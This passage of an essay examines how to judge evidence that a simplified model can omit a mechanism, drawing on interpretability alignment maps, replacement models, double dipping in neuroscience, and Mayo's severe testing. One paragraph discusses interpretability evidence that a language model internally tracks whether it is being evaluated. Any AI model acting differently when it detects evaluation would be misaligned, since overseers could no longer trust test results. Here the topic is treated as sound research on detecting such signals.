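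Sutter and colleagues then moved the activity to many points in the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with a carry differed from sums without one along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. For a real feature, subject-verb agreement in number, the inputs instead lay in the regions that produced their own outputs. When the researchers removed both coordinates from the model, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when they removed two random ones. The coordinates chosen by the map could control the answer, but the model barely needed them for addition. Other parts might have compensated for the loss, as the backup heads did in GPT-2, so the ablation alone doesn't show whether the model normally uses these coordinates to add. The model may also store the carry in some other form.

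In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described a similar effect, "interpretability illusions", in which a swap works by combining a direction that has no effect on the output with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that a real feature may also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so this alone doesn't make a feature false. Their reply is less convincing for parasite features, because the gender direction may affect other outputs, such as the choice between "he" and "she", and still have nothing to do with the verb.

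### Charging for the map's complexity

Another reply is to allow flexible maps but penalize their complexity. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, small models trained to read a property such as part of speech from a network's activity. A powerful enough probe may learn to compute the property itself rather than read it from the network. Proposals included reporting accuracy at several levels of complexity and measuring how many bits it takes to describe the probe's results. Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never settled.

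The case for penalizing a map's complexity is strong when the map is a lookup table. With 1,000 inputs, there are 999,000 ways to pair a base input with a different source input, and the map in the proof may need a separate entry for each. A map to a variable the network stores doesn't have to grow with the number of pairs.

In an experiment consistent with this, Sutter and colleagues tested an odd algorithm for the two-pair task. Its only intermediate step is to copy the first item. The flexible map scored over 99% on a training set of 1,000 examples but at most 55% on one of 1.28 million. The researchers found no sign that the network had lost the information, so the map probably lacked the capacity to learn so many examples.

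The complexity of the map required can also show how a network changes as it learns. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer map worked both before and throughout training, while maps with one or two layers worked only later in training. This suggests that training put the relevant information into a simpler form.

But there is no rule for how much extra accuracy justifies an extra layer. If a linear map scores 90% and an eight-layer map scores 100%, the eight-layer map may have captured a real nonlinear code or computed more of the result itself. Penalizing complexity also does little to prevent parasite features, because the map that produced the false carry was only slightly more complex than a rotation.

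### Testing on new inputs and new interventions

A lookup table should fail on inputs it has never seen. In the main language model experiment, the training and test sentences were different but shared many names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, the flexible map no longer worked on the untrained model, so the earlier perfect scores from untrained models had depended on familiar names. On the trained model, the flexible map still scored 100%, and a linear map also did fairly well.

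This is the most successful reply so far, but it doesn't always work. In the tasks with two or three pairs, the items were random vectors, so the test inputs were new. The flexible map still aligned some random networks and matched both algorithms in the table. New examples from the same distribution may not be different enough to expose a false map. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) makes the related point that abstractions learned from data may hold only in environments like the one the data came from.

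Geiger and colleagues give generalization a different role. They compare the theorem with Hilary Putnam and John Searle's argument that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost any object implements almost any computation. Philosophers such as David Chalmers replied that the causal relations between the object's parts must also match those in the computation. The theorem is a stronger version of the argument because its maps also meet this causal requirement.

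Geiger and colleagues accept the result. They say that a network implements an algorithm if any map makes the interventions agree, because such a map lets a researcher control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every implementation explains the network's behavior. Researchers usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, and an algorithm explains a network well if it helps them predict this. For example, a child who solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing pairs should also be able to solve it with shapes and arrows.

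On this view, the disagreement is partly about words, because both sides agree that a perfect score under an unrestricted map explains little. The choice of map also becomes an empirical question. Geiger and colleagues cite a study by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's answers to altered versions of a task, including cases where other methods could fail. Such predictions are better evidence than another high score on the original task, because they can turn out to be wrong.

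Testing a map on new interventions is as important as testing it on new inputs. After training a map on swaps of one variable, a researcher can test it on swaps of two variables together, on states between the usual values, and on changes to the unused coordinates. Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this kind by moving the activity across a plane, and found a flaw in a feature that had passed ordinary interchange tests on held-out sums.

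### Comparing with a network that works differently

Researchers can also train the same kind of map on a random network. If it scores as well there, its score on the trained network is not evidence of what that network learned. The flexible map fails this comparison because it also scored 100% on untrained language models. With separate names, however, only the trained model reached a high score.

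A higher score on the trained network than on a random one may show only that training produced something useful for the map, since the two networks differ in almost every respect. The parasite features would probably pass this comparison, because an untrained model is unlikely to have one direction that clearly separates the inputs and another that reliably controls the answer.

A trained network that uses a different algorithm is a better control. The table shows that this control can distinguish between maps, since the linear map's score dropped when the algorithm was wrong and the flexible map's score hardly did. For a large language model, however, nobody has a second version known to use a rival algorithm.

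A researcher can instead keep the network and test an algorithm that must be false. In normal addition, a carry changes the answer by 10, but Sutter and colleagues found that their map could also make the carry signal change it by other amounts. In another task, they made a review's sentiment depend on whether it was about food or entertainment. If a map can align a false algorithm with the network as well as it aligns the proposed one, the proposed alignment is little evidence for the proposed algorithm.

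Sun and Toneva compare networks' internal activity without fitting a map to an algorithm. To check their method, they wrote six programs that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates. They built 100 networks from each program. On a scale where 1 means that two groups of networks are indistinguishable, pairs of different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting program and a duplicate-checking program averaged 0.01. The method can therefore detect differences between algorithms that comparing accuracy would miss. But it measures similarity by how well a linear function converts one network's activity into another's, so it also relies on an assumption about how networks store information.

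## The objection that the test is circular

Anyone who compares a model with its target has to choose what to compare. Critics can therefore object that the evidence for an omission claim is circular, because the same view of what matters shapes both the model and its tests.

Suppose a modeler thinks that neuropeptides have little effect on how a fly feeds, and builds a simulated fly without them. For the same reason, the modeler tests whether the fly extends its proboscis within a second of tasting sugar, but not how its appetite changes over a day. The model passes, and the modeler concludes that neuropeptides are irrelevant to feeding. A colleague points out that real flies eat more after going without food and the simulated one doesn't. The modeler replies that hunger is outside the model's scope. The modeler was almost certain to find neuropeptides irrelevant, because he or she had set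 aside the results most likely to show otherwise.

This is a different charge from affirming the consequent. In that fallacy, the conclusion doesn't follow from the match. Here it follows too easily, because the modeler assumed it when choosing the tests. The charge combines three complaints:

- The modeler defines relevance by the behaviors they chose to test.
- The modeler picked a level of detail because it produced a match, and now cites the same match as evidence for that level.
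- The modeler trained the model to do well on the score that they now cite as evidence.

A modeler may be guilty of one of these and innocent of the others.

### Relevance depends on the chosen behaviors

The modeler chooses which behavior to explain, but that choice doesn't determine which details matter to it. Miłkowski (2015), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, gives the example of a mousetrap. If the phenomenon is the trap's capacity to catch mice, it doesn't matter which company made the metal parts, because changing the company wouldn't change that capacity. If one company's springs had been too weak, the company would have mattered, whatever the modeler believed. Similarly, Shiu and colleagues chose feeding as a behavior for their fly model to predict, and the model still got the Usnea neurons wrong.

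The test would be circular if "relevant" meant "included in a good explanation" and a good explanation meant one that includes everything relevant. Miłkowski avoids this by defining causal relevance through interventions, so that a factor is relevant if changing it would change the phenomenon.

Miłkowski argues that nobody can judge whether a simulation is complete until its makers have said what it should explain. Blue Brain, a very detailed simulation of about 10,000 neurons from a young rat's cortex, drew on around 15,000 experiments. But it wasn't built to explain any particular capacity, so nobody could tell which details were relevant. Researchers later used it to study the slow electrical signals that electrodes pick up from groups of neurons. In the simulation, these signals came mainly from the neurons' active currents, whereas others had attributed them mainly to currents at synapses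 and the passive currents that follow. Because the researchers had chosen a specific phenomenon to explain, they could also justify leaving out certain parts of the axons, which probably contributed very little to the signals.

Spaun, a simulation with 2.5 million simplified neurons, leaves out molecular detail and performs eight tasks, such as copying handwritten digits and recalling lists. Its main purpose is to explain how a brain switches flexibly between tasks, but its makers didn't specify exactly what such switching involves. People find it hard to switch away from a task they have been strongly engaged in, and Spaun doesn't reproduce this difficulty. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the model was supposed to reproduce it, which nobody stated. The charge of circularity is fair in such a case, because a defender can decide after seeing a result whether it counts.

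Modelers can avoid this circularity by stating the model's scope before they test it, though they may still need to revise that scope. For example, psychologists offered many explanations for people's mistakes on the Wason task, a reasoning puzzle, before other researchers argued that its ambiguous wording had produced several different phenomena. A modeler who changes the scope after a failure needs new tests, because they used the old results to choose the new scope.

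A claim that holds within its stated scope may fail outside it. Suppose a model omits a chemical that shifts a neuron's firing rate by 1% per minute, and the modeler accepts errors of up to 5%. In one-minute tests, the error stays within that tolerance, so the modeler can discover that the chemical is irrelevant without assuming it. After ten minutes the error is 10%, and the chemical can no longer be called irrelevant.

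The tests also can't show that the modeler asked a useful question. Miłkowski points out that a philosopher may care only about the mathematical function a cash register performs, while a service engineer who wants to predict breakdowns has to know how its parts do the calculation. A critic can still object that the modeler chose an unimportant behavior, or a conveniently easy one, however well the model matches the system.

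### Choosing a level because it matched

Suppose a modeler fits 1-, 10- and 100-compartment versions of a neuron model to the same recordings and keeps the smallest one that matches. Those recordings helped select the model, so its match with them is weaker evidence than it looks.

Neuroscientists call a common version of this mistake double dipping. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte et al., 2009) describes how it happens in brain imaging. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes called voxels. Researchers pick the voxels that respond most differently to two conditions, then use the same data to report how large the difference is. Of 134 brain-imaging papers surveyed from five leading journals in 2008, 42% contained at least one such analysis.

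Selection can produce an impressive result from noise. Suppose 1,000 voxels have no real response, and their measured values are random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The ten highest values will average about 2.7. If researchers scan the same ten voxels again, the new values will average about 0. Kriegeskorte and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the effect in data that are independent of the data used for selection.

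Trying many models has the same effect. If 20 wrong models each have an independent 5% chance of passing a test by luck, at least one will pass 64% of the time. A second test on new data would eliminate most of those that passed by luck.

But the second data set has to remain untouched. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo describes a model from Duke University that supposedly predicted which chemotherapy would help a cancer patient. A student reported that the developers had kept only the samples that fitted the model best in cross-validation, which is meant to check the model on data held back from fitting. They had removed over half of the original samples. When researchers elsewhere kept the training and test samples separate, the model's predictions were no better than chance.

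Philosophers of science discuss the same problem under the name use-novelty. Data are use-novel for a hypothesis if nobody used them to construct it. Mayo (2014) states the underlying rule that data used to build a hypothesis shouldn't count again in its favor. Data collected before the hypothesis was proposed can still be use-novel. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, gives the example of Mercury's orbit. Astronomers knew its details long before general relativity, but those details still support the theory because Einstein didn't use them to construct it. By the same reasoning, modelers can test a new model on decades-old recordings that they didn't use to build it.

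Worrall doesn't accept the rule in its simplest form, because scientists quite properly use data to fill in the details of a theory. A physicist who accepts that light is a wave can find its wavelength by shining it through two slits and measuring the pattern of bright fringes on a screen:

λ = dX / √(X² + D²)

Here λ is the wavelength, d the distance between the slits, D the distance to the screen, and X the distance from the central fringe to the next one. If d is 0.1 millimeters, D is 1 meter and X is 5.89 millimeters, the wavelength is about 589 nanometers. The measurement strongly supports this value for anyone who already accepts the wave theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* calls this kind of support conditional confirmation. The measurement does little to support the wave theory itself, because a different fringe distance would simply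 have given a different wavelength. Doubling the distance between the slits tests the theory better, because the theory then predicts a fringe at about 2.95 millimeters, which a new measurement could contradict.

The distinction applies to the earlier example, in which the target was y = x + h and the model y = 1.5x left out h. If a model without h is adequate, the data support the coefficient of 1.5, but they don't support the assumption that such a model is adequate, which is the omission claim.

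In *Severe Testing* (2025), Mayo thinks that reusing data isn't the real fault. A claim has passed a severe test if it agrees with the data and probably would not have agreed so well had it been false. In Mayo's example, a teacher calculates the average SAT score of a class, which builds a hypothesis entirely from the data. The hypothesis was bound to fit whatever the scores were, but it still passes a severe test because the calculation couldn't have produced a false average. Worrall agrees that the scores are conclusive, but finds it odd to call the result a hypothesis.

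The disagreement between Worrall and Mayo makes little difference to the example with h. On Worrall's account, the fit supports only the coefficient, and on Mayo's it is a poor test of the decision to omit h, because the line would have fitted equally well whether or not h mattered.

The choice of level can also depend on the researcher's method. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that researchers tend to assume a behavior is organized at whatever level their method gave promising results. They recommend treating the level as a hypothesis and testing neighboring levels. For example, scientists can decode what task an animal is doing from the combined activity of neurons in its prefrontal cortex, even after excluding every neuron that responds selectively to the task. A researcher who studied only selective neurons would miss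 the task information carried by the others.

### How much a pass should change belief

New data from the same conditions can correct for selection, but the test may still be one that the model would pass even if X mattered. The size of this problem is easy to calculate. If someone is deciding between two possibilities, that X is irrelevant and that X is relevant, a pass changes the odds as follows:

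new odds = old odds × (chance of passing if X is irrelevant) / (chance of passing if X is relevant)

The table shows the results for someone who starts at even odds, or 50%.

| | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing if X is irrelevant | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Chance of passing if X is relevant | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Belief that X is irrelevant after a pass | 51% | 90% |
| Belief that X is irrelevant after a failure | 33% | 10% |

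The model is more likely to pass the weak test, but passing it means almost nothing. Failing it is more informative.

Starting from even odds, it would take 41 independent passes on the weak test to raise belief in the model to 90%. Tests run under the same conditions are rarely independent. If a model passes once because X happened to be constant, it will probably pass the next 40 times for the same reason, so belief should stay close to 51%.

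Starting beliefs also affect the conclusion. Someone who has good reason to think that X matters, and gives only a 10% chance that it is irrelevant, should raise that chance to 50% after a pass on the strong test.

Mayo wouldn't present severity this way. Severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is, and Mayo warns that comparing two hypotheses can mislead when there are others. For example, seeing one white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white looks overwhelmingly better by comparison, even though one swan has hardly tested the 90% figure.

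The warning applies here because "X is relevant" covers many possibilities. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to X being irrelevant, 25% to it making a small contribution and 25% to it making a large one. The chances of passing a test in these three cases are 95%, 90% and 5%. After a pass, belief that X is irrelevant rises only to 67%, but belief in a large contribution falls from 25% to less than 2%. The pass is good evidence that X doesn't contribute much, but almost no evidence that it contributes nothing. Mayo similarly recommends reporting how large an effect the data can rule out instead of a simple pass or fail.

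All these calculations require an estimate of how often a model would pass if X mattered. Modelers can get this estimate from test systems in which they have planted a mechanism, as with replacement models.

### When the score was the training objective

Low error on the training examples is poor evidence for anything except that the training worked. Testing on new examples largely answers this objection to the prediction claim, because a model that had only memorized its training data would do badly on them.

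New examples don't protect the omission claim in the same way, because a trained model's parameters may contain the effects of X, just as the coefficient of 1.5 contained the effects of h. In some cases, the score can't distinguish the possibilities at all. A local replacement model matches the original network on its prompt however bad the transcoder is, so someone who started at 50% should still be at 50% after the match. The same applies to a perfect score from an alignment map flexible enough to fit almost any algorithm to almost any network.

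*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) examines a method whose training objective is easily mistaken for a test of truth. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of a language model. One writes a short English description of the model's internal activity, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activity. The description could still be wrong about what the activity does, much as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents.

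The developers of these autoencoders also tested descriptions of a model as believing it was being evaluated. When they made the prompts more realistic and altered the model's internal activity, the share of such descriptions changed as expected. This is good evidence that something inside the model tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. But Šekrst and Geld point out that it's weak evidence of a belief about being evaluated, because a signal for how artificial a prompt looks would have changed in the same way. A test that is severe for one claim can therefore be poor for a more specific one.

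### Varying the omitted mechanism

A modeler can answer much of the charge of circularity by varying X directly while holding the model's variables fixed. The outcome then depends on the target system. If X affects the chosen behavior, the behavior will change regardless of what the modeler expects or how the model was trained. For instance, held-out interventions on area B revealed errors in generic cortical models that had fitted undisturbed activity best.

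But researchers also choose their interventions, and the choice affects the answer. Removing a hormone doesn't show what happens when its level doubles. The speed of an intervention can also matter. Hu, Jiang and colleagues describe experiments on a brain region that zebra finches use when singing. Suddenly silencing the region disrupts the song, but birds with permanent damage there eventually recover it. Sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive the region's signals, so it can make the region look more necessary than it is.

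Backups cause the opposite error by making a relevant mechanism look irrelevant, as when ablating GPT-2's name mover heads barely changed its answers. Suppose X is equally likely to be relevant or irrelevant, and half of all relevant mechanisms have a backup. With the strong test from the table, a relevant mechanism without a backup passes as irrelevant 10% of the time. If one with a backup passes 90% of the time, relevant mechanisms pass 50% of the time on average. A pass then raises the probability that X is irrelevant to only 64%, compared with 90% if there were no backups.

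Researchers can look for backups by disabling several parts together. In mice preparing a movement, neurons in both halves of the brain hold the plan during a delay. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the planned pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the delay ended. Hu, Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

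Researchers can rarely try every combination. Ten omitted parts can be disabled in 1,023 combinations, and 20 parts in more than a million. Researchers have to use their existing views about the system to decide which combinations to try, so those views affect what they are likely to find. But the views don't determine the result of any given experiment.

### Judging a test without knowing the answer

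The sociologist Harry Collins described a related problem in *Changing Order* (1985). In the late 1960s, the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves with large aluminum bars, but other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. To decide who was right, physicists needed to know which detectors worked. But a working detector was one that gave the correct result, so they first needed to know whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth. Collins called this the experimenter's regress and argued that experiments alone couldn't end it. He wrote that physicists settled the dispute partly by judging one another's competence and credibility.

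Modelers face a similar regress. A good test of a simplified model is one the model will fail if it leaves out something relevant. Modelers therefore seem to need to know what is relevant before they can tell whether a test is good.

One reply is to calibrate the test. Weber's critics sent artificial pulses of energy into the detectors and compared how well different groups picked them up. Modelers can similarly plant a known mechanism in an artificial system and check whether the test finds it, as the simulated zebrafish allowed. Calibration weakens the regress but doesn't remove it. Collins noted that calibrating with pulses assumes that gravitational waves would affect a detector in the same way. A test that catches a planted mechanism may also miss a real one that works differently.

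The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes a more hopeful precedent in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early scientists couldn't check a thermometer against the true temperature, because they had no other way to measure it. They began with the sensation of hot and cold and accepted instruments that mostly agreed with it. They then used the instruments to correct the sensation. For example, the same lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but a thermometer gives one reading. In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault improved the standard further by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better.

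Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Each standard relies on an earlier one and can also correct it. Thermometers that agree could all be wrong, but Regnault's check could still eliminate bad ones without anyone knowing the true temperature.

Research on prions, the misfolded proteins that cause certain brain diseases, shows how scientists can test a hypothesis and a method together. In Mayo's account, researchers suspected that a misfolded protein spreads by forcing normal copies into its own shape. This takes years in nature, so they sped it up by repeatedly breaking up clumps of the misfolded protein. The method made sense only if the hypothesis was roughly right, and the method's results were then used to support the hypothesis. But either the hypothesis or the method could have failed, and interventions provided separate evidence. Mice without the normal protein couldn't catch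 the disease, and restoring the protein made them vulnerable again.

Models can improve in this way too. Shiu and colleagues began with the view that wiring and transmitter type were enough to predict much of the fly's behavior. The error about the Usnea neurons showed that this view was incomplete, which a circular test could not have done.

However, repeated revision may produce only the forced empirical adequacy that Oreskes and colleagues describe. A revision counts as an improvement only if the new model succeeds at something the modeler didn't use to make the change.

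### Scores that leave out structure

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that some scores can't support a claim about mechanism, however high they are. They consider scientists who train an opaque model to predict a phenomenon, explain how the model works, and treat the explanation as an account of the phenomenon.

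Scientists usually justify this step by measuring reliability, which compares the model's predictions with the phenomenon's outcomes, and faithfulness, which compares the explanation with the model. Neither measure uses the phenomenon's own structure. Two models that always give the correct output by different internal steps are therefore equally reliable, and each can have a perfectly faithful explanation. At most one of them works as the phenomenon does, and the two scores together cannot show which one, if either, does.

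Oh and Jin illustrate the problem with neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images but relied partly on the markers that show the left and right sides of the body. Images of infected and uninfected people had come from different sources, which the markers helped to distinguish. The explanations correctly showed that the networks used the markers. The networks' performance fell by about half on images from new hospitals.

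A misleading feature is harder to detect when it accompanies the disease in every available data set, as the way technicians position patients could. A model that relied only on positioning would ignore the disease and still pass every test. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would reveal the problem. If the data include no such patients, researchers could add signs of disease to an image without changing the position, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Both options require some knowledge of the disease or the ward that isn't in the scores.

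The argument also applies to replacement models. If the phenomenon is the original network and the opaque model is a transcoder, reliability is how well the transcoder matches the network, and faithfulness is how well an attribution graph describes the transcoder. Both can be perfect while the graph gives the wrong mechanism for the original network. This happened in the toy network, where the transcoder replaced a two-step computation with a one-step lookup table.

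Šekrst and Geld make the same complaint about judging replacement models by their outputs. They argue that this criterion treats two mechanisms as equally faithful if they always behave alike in the tests. They also accept that interventions on the original network reduce the problem. In the test that swapped Texas for California, for instance, the answer came from the original model. A transcoder that misrepresented the computation would probably have predicted effects that didn't appear. The features still came from the transcoder, so the test wasn't fully independent of it, but it was much more severe than comparing outputs.

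One could reply to Oh and Jin by building the phenomenon's known structure into the model, as researchers do when they constrain a neural network with a connectome. A faithful explanation of the network would then describe some real structure. Oh and Jin answer that the modeler put that structure there, so researchers didn't discover it from the scores. The model can also differ from the phenomenon in any detail the constraint doesn't fix, such as how each neuron responds.

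Oh and Jin's argument succeeds against anyone who relies on the two scores alone, but reliability can still be evidence about structure. Suppose that models with the right structure pass a demanding test on unfamiliar conditions 90% of the time, while models with the wrong structure pass 10% of the time. A pass then raises belief in the right structure from 50% to 90%, even though the test compared only outputs. A pass is no evidence in their extreme case, where both models are correct on every possible input and so always pass.

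Oh and Jin could correctly reply that the figures of 90% and 10% are information from outside the scores. They accept that such information, including evidence from interventions on the phenomenon, can support claims about structure, so their conclusion is compatible with testing an omission claim by varying X. The researcher needs some prior knowledge to do this, such as knowing that a drug blocks one receptor and leaves others alone. But this doesn't make the test circular, because that knowledge doesn't include whether blocking the receptor will change the behavior.
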